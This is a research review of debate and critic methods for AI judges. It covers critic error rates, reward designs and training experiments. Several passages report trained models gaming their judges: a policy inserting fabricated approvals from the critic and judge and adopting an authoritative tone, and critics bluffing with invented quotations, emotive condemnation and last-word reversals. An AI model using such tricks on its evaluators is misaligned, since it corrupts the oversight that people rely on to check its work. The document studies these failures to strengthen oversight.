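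The gain may be smaller in mathematics because an objection to a step doesn't show whether the final number is wrong. While preparing these experiments, Elasky and colleagues collected recent olympiad problems to test whether models were reaching right answers through bad reasoning because they had memorised the answers. The models also reached right answers through bad reasoning on the new problems.

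### Michael's two objections

Julian Michael's first objection was that macro-F1 favours a balanced mix of verdicts, even from a judge that is guessing. Michael compared two judges that guess at random, one accepting half of all answers and the other 90%, when right and wrong answers are equally common. Michael's comment gave their scores as 0.50 and 0.18. The second score should be about 0.40, so the bias is real but smaller than Michael suggested.

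Elasky and colleagues calculated how well a judge would score by guessing if it accepted answers as often as the real judge. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the real judge accepted 79.0% of answers after a debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Guessing at those rates gives macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point. The measured difference was 14 points.

They also recalculated all eight comparisons using balanced accuracy, which rises by half as much as J.

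| Proposer and critic, judge | Task | Change in accuracy, consultancy to debate | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | +5.0 | +5.8 |
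| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.6 | −0.7 |

The first five changes in balanced accuracy are statistically significant and the last three aren't, the same pattern as in macro-F1. This rules out the first objection for the comparison with consultancy. The derived J figures for the puzzles and code support the same conclusion for the comparison with the bare answer, but the June post doesn't include the error rates needed to calculate J for mathematics.

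Michael's other objection, that the experiment tests a "scaffolded grader" instead of adversarial debate, depends on the critic being free to agree. In the earlier weak-judge experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the opponent had to disagree with the first debater. Elasky and colleagues say they let their critic choose a side at Kenton's suggestion, as the fairest match for a consultant that chooses its own answer. In their prompt for code, they also described the exercise as a collaborative review in which both participants could win.

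They also described a reward scheme that could make this game worth training on, though they haven't yet trained any models with it. When the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if the answer is wrong, and neither gains or loses otherwise. The penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer is meant to stop the critic from endorsing everything.

The objection matters most for trained debaters, which the May and June experiments didn't test. Michael had worked on an adversarial version. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long texts. Judges became more accurate when the debaters had learned to win, but the researchers found no such improvement for consultants trained to persuade. More recently, Kenton and colleagues found that a policy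 trained against an AI judge fooled it less when an opponent took part in the training.

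## Critics that miss flaws, invent them, or are trained to win

A judge that relies on its critic is more likely to accept a wrong answer the critic endorses and to reject a right answer the critic objects to. Elasky and colleagues counted both kinds of critic error in their five pairings. None of these critics had been trained as a critic.

| Critic and task | Endorsed a wrong answer (share of all cases) | Objected to a right answer (share of all cases) | Wrong answers missed | Objections that were false |
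|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 8.3% | 0.8% | 22% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6, puzzles | 20.2% | 1.7% | 51% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 7.2% | 3.5% | 27% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 17.3% | 3.0% | 53% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 13.0% | 10.7% | 37% | 33% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. Every critic missed flaws more often than it invented them, and two of the five endorsed about half of the wrong answers they were given. The instructions probably contributed to the missed flaws. On code, the prompt told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution and warned that it would lose if it disagreed with a program the judge accepted.

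False objections were much rarer on puzzles than on code, but the puzzle figures come from very few cases. The 0.8% is one puzzle out of 120, and the 1.7% is two out of 119. The three code critics made about 170 false objections between them.

### A false trace and an imaginary bug

On Codeforces problem 391_C3, a critic reasoned its way to a false objection. The proposer's program was correct and passed all ten hidden tests. On the first sample input, the program's counter starts at 3 and drops at the end of each pass through the main loop, first to 1 and then to 0. The program computes an answer only once the counter is below 2.

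The critic traced the program by hand but left out the line that lowers the counter. In its trace, the counter stayed at 3, the program never computed an answer, and the output was −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace.

This objection looks like a valid one because it names an input, gives the right output and claims that the program prints something else. Running the program would have settled the matter, but the judge couldn't run it and could only redo the trace by hand. Elasky and colleagues found that 65% to 85% of the false objections they reviewed on code rested on wrong traces like this one.

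They think puzzles produce fewer false objections because an invented rule has to fit several worked examples. One of the puzzle critics' few false objections was a simpler mistake. The critic worked out the right rule and predicted the same row as the proposer, but then misread a 6 in the proposer's row as a 7. It declared 7 an illegal colour and kept to this even after the proposer quoted the row again. A judge can check the claim that the cell holds a 7 by looking at that cell.

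The explanation is reasonable, but it accounts better for why a judge believes a false trace than for why an untrained critic produces one. Some of the gap may also reflect the critics' ability, since Gemini and Opus criticised only puzzles, while the Qwen and gpt-oss models criticised only programs. On code, Qwen3.5-35B invented flaws three times as often as the larger Qwen model.

Judges invent flaws too. On problem 1154_E, one judge overruled both debaters, claiming that the program writes to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last item. The code prevents that write.

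To support its claim, the judge traced the third sample input twice, getting 1121212 and then 1111122. The program prints 1121122, which is correct. Because the two traces disagreed, the judge should have recognized that at least one was wrong.

### Catching more flaws without inventing more

The problem is older than AI judges. William Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*, reported a similar benefit for people reviewing model-written code. Elasky and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that such critics can also report problems that don't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so a better model doesn't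 automatically make the critic's job easier.

A critic that objects more readily will usually catch more real flaws and invent more false ones. For example, the gpt-oss code critic rejected 47% of wrong programs and 4% of right ones, while the smaller Qwen critic rejected 63% of wrong programs and 16% of right ones. Their Youden's J values are nearly the same, at 0.42 and 0.46, so they differ mainly in how readily they object.

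As the policy improves, a larger share of a critic's objections will also be false, unless the critic improves too. A third of the smaller Qwen critic's objections were false when 65% of the programs were right. If training raised the share of right programs to 95% and the critic's error rates stayed the same, 83% of its objections would be false, because so few programs would be wrong. A judge that had learned early in training to accept this critic's objections would then reject many right answers. At the same 95%, only about a quarter of the objections from Gemini's critic on the puzzles would be false.

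### What different rewards teach a critic

Training can change how readily a critic objects, and the direction depends on what earns the reward.

The simplest rule rewards the critic whenever the judge rejects the proposer's answer. The critic then gains from any objection that makes rejection more likely, whether or not the objection is true. Suppose an answer is right and the judge would reject it 5% of the time if the critic agreed that it was right. Inventing a flaw increases the critic's expected reward if it raises the chance of rejection above 5%. The rule encourages the critic to search hard for real flaws, since a real flaw should be easier to defend, but it never rewards the critic for admitting that there are none.

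A developer can instead reward the critic for reaching the correct verdict and leave it free to agree. If true labels are available, the critic should object whenever it thinks the answer is more likely wrong than right. But developers usually lack these labels and have to use the judge's ruling instead.

The untested scheme that Elasky and colleagues described works this way: a disagreement has one winner and one loser, and agreement on a wrong answer costs both sides. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, let every gain or loss be one point, and suppose for the moment that the judge is always right:

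expected reward for objecting = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

expected reward for agreeing = −p

Objecting has a higher expected reward when p is above one third. This slightly favors objecting, which may be sensible for critics that miss as many flaws as the ones in the table.

The protection is weaker when the judge can be fooled. If the judge rejects the right answer 5% of the time when the critic agrees with it, the critic now loses 0.05 points on average by agreeing. Inventing a flaw gives it a better average score if the flaw persuades the judge more than 47.5% of the time. Freedom to agree therefore raises the success rate a bluff needs from 5% to 47.5%, but a critic that can win half of its bluffs still has a reason to make them.

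A third possibility is to reward the critic for a test that exposes the flaw, rather than for its verdict. On code, the critic would earn its reward by naming a permitted input on which the program prints the wrong output. The false trace in 391_C3 would earn nothing, because the program prints 3 when run. Elasky and colleagues recommend this kind of reward, and would also ask the critic to state which premise would change the verdict if it were false. They haven't trained a critic this way. The closest system in use is DeepSeek's meta-verifier for proofs, which lowered a judge's reward when it reported faults that did not exist.

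Rewarding critics only for tests works well for programs but badly for research proposals. A critic gets nothing for a true objection that it can't turn into a test, such as an unproved step or a hidden assumption in a research plan, so it would stop looking for those.

### Training a policy against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) describes the most direct test of whether a critic protects training from an exploitable judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Earlier work, including that of Arnesen and colleagues, trained debaters on questions with two possible answers and assigned each debater a side. With that setup, researchers could test whether judges improved, but not whether a model learned to give better answers of its own.

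The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them itself, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

In the single-player baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The reward, r, was the share of votes that accepted the solution. The debate version added a critique before the vote and gave the critic a reward of 1 − r, so if six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This rule rewards the critic whenever the proposer loses. One model played both proposer and critic, and learned from both roles. A third version used the true answers to reward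 the policy, to show how far training could go with a perfect judge. The other two used true answers only to measure progress.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, a gain of only 2.1 points. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. They write in a summary of the work that accuracy in the baseline peaked early and then fell, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

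The difference matters because a developer without true answers doesn't know when to stop. The 72.6% is the baseline's peak, chosen with labels the developer wouldn't have, so in practice the baseline would often do worse than the table suggests.

The researchers tracked the judge using the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correlation fell steadily in the baseline but held up much longer in the debate. It doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, but in the baseline, rewards rose as accuracy fell, which points clearly to false acceptances.

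The size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, the baseline pools three, and the figure for true answers comes from one run. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

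Debate also ran at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. A policy that changes more slowly will probably take longer to find a judge's weaknesses, with or without a critic. An equally slow baseline would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.

### How the policy learned to fool an unaided judge

Without a critic, the policy gradually came to rely on persuasion instead of mathematics. It took shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone, and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It also began adding remarks that implied the judge or a critic had already approved its solution. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

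In one late example, a boss delivers nine letters in order to a secretary, who types them from the top of a pile. At lunch, a colleague knows only that letter 8 has been typed, and the problem is to count the possible orders for typing the rest. The policy reasoned that letter 9 comes next, followed by whichever of the first seven letters are still in the pile. Each of those seven is either there or not, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possible orders. The solution then repeated this conclusion many times, with approving comments attributed to the critic and the judge, and the judge accepted it.

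The answer is wrong because letter 9 needn't come first. If letters 2 and 5 are in the pile at lunch, the secretary could type letter 5, receive letter 9 and type it, and finish with letter 2. The policy's 128 orders are all possible but don't include this one, so there are at least 129. A critic could have refuted the answer with this example, without working out the true total of 704.

This kind of trick is dangerous in training because it works on every question. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the policy trained on true answers did well on the problems it had seen and noticeably worse on new ones. Rewards from the judge carried over to new problems much better. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific. But the bugs that weak unit tests missed differed from task to task,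 and the policy never learned to exploit them.

The researchers also tried to protect the judge without a critic. When they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the policy exploited it faster, because the judge chose solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring the policy to write in short numbered steps lowered the peak, and a rapid decline followed.

### What the critic learned

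The prompt in these runs told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions, raised only errors that changed the final answer, and did not mislead the judge. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

A second prompt told the critic openly to argue against the solution, and training with it produced the same behaviour. The critic was rewarded for rejections under both prompts, and the difference in instructions stopped mattering. Training also led the proposer to ignore its instructions, though with a more welcome result. The researchers told it to give convincing wrong answers, but it learned to solve the problems because right answers received more reward.

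Some of what the critic learned was useful. One problem required finding the smallest possible product of two expressions whose sum is 8. The proposer gave about 3.62 as the lowest possible value of one expression and calculated the product from that. The critic objected that no positive numbers give that value, the judge confirmed this with its own algebra, and the solution lost. The critic refuted the solution without finding the true minimum. This is a clearer case of a critic acting as a falsifier than either of the success stories in Elasky and colleagues' paper.

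The critic also learned to nitpick, complaining, for instance, that a problem didn't say whether its numbers were real or complex. Such complaints sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority. In another debate, the critic attacked a correct solution for its handling of a special case, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. A judge that reasons at length can evidently resist a fair number of these objections.

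The same judge was easily swayed when the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it answered and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Against this weaker judge, the critic now relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold type or capitals.

Even so, the policy trained with this critic did better than the one trained without a critic, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer helped further. With the rebuttal, the policy trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critique alone. The weakened judge was less accurate from the start, but its accuracy declined no faster than the normal judge's. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than its initial accuracy, which fits the evidence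 that exploitable errors do more damage than frequent ones.

The rebuttal result also qualifies Elasky and colleagues' advice that one critique is enough. With the normal judge, a rebuttal didn't help in training either. It helped when the judge was weak and the critic had learned to bluff, and untrained critics give a proposer much less to rebut.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

None of this worked until the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and could sometimes dominate, though the policy's accuracy remained stable.

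Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit is a crude restraint because it cuts off honest explanations along with padding. A hundred words are enough to say that a value is unattainable, but may be too few to explain a subtle error in a long proof, and a confound in an experimental design could take even longer to explain.

In the separate experiment with true labels, a critic rewarded for the truth was slow to learn how to convince the judge, though such a critic would seem to need less restraint. One reason may be that it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones, whereas the critic in the main experiment only had to attack.

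The researchers also tried debates that allowed a draw, and debates with a fixed critic that didn't learn. In preliminary runs, neither did better than the judge alone. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the policy. These early results are only weak evidence against having an untrained critic check each answer once, which would take little compute.

### When the critic wins by fooling the judge

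Kenton and colleagues contrast their experiment with a concurrent one in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge. Its researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, an older collection of contest questions. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, and the critic's reward again depended on the proposer losing.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more right answers. In a longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke last, it learned to call the solution correct in its first message and then denounce it in its final one, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge resisted for longer but eventually also rejected more and more right answers.

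Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and with the weak judge it ended higher than that of a policy trained without a critic. If a judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, J is still 0.15, so learning slows but still favours right answers. Learning would stop if the critic won every time.

A critic that fools the judge causes false rejections, whereas a proposer that fools it causes false acceptances, which reward the answers that contain the trick. As long as the critic's trick works equally well against every answer, it doesn't push the policy toward any particular kind of answer. If it worked better against one style, the policy would presumably drop that style, as it does with other systematic false rejections.

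Several things could explain why the critic learned to bluff here and not in the Google DeepMind runs. Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, so the team running that experiment had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly words or parts of words) to leave room for improvement. A critic facing mostly right answers has few real flaws to find, so bluffing is its best route to a reward. The judge in the Qwen experiment was also weaker, the critic could write more than 150 words, and it spoke last in the longer debates. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and the main Qwen results come from a single random seed.

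### Choosing the best of several critiques

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question by selecting among sampled outputs instead of training. This work, cited earlier as a warning about optimising speeches, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters. For each question in the main experiment, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the best-scoring of several solutions and the critic answered with its most damaging critique.

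If there are N solutions, ranked from 1 for the worst to N for the best, the chance that a particular solution is the best of n random draws is:

chance = (rank ÷ N)^n − ((rank − 1) ÷ N)^n

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of selection, up from 2% without optimisation, and a solution in the middle of the ranking has almost no chance. Raising the number of draws, n, therefore imitates the pressure of training without changing the model. The researchers can also apply this pressure to the proposer and the critic separately, which is hard to do when one model plays both roles.

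On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive but less often correct. When a critic was added, accuracy rose instead. Making the critic choose its most damaging critique brought almost no further gain. The same held for simple grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where letting the proposer think longer helped more than debate.

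These results seem to contradict the finding that a fixed critic is no better than none. Arcadia Alignment calls its own result inconclusive, because the method can't detect small gains from a better critic and the main experiment had only 28 questions. The two approaches also differ in that selection only picks from what the model already writes, one question at a time, while training can make a rare habit nearly universal, as happened with the approving remarks in the Google DeepMind baseline's solutions. A policy might likewise learn what a fixed critic always misses over a long training run, but it has little chance to do so when the critic only selects among ten drafts.

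The critics in the selection experiments were also handicapped because the researchers had turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money. A critic therefore had to search for flaws in text the judge could read. It often claimed several flaws and withdrew them one after another before finding a real one, and by then the judge was inclined to disbelieve it.
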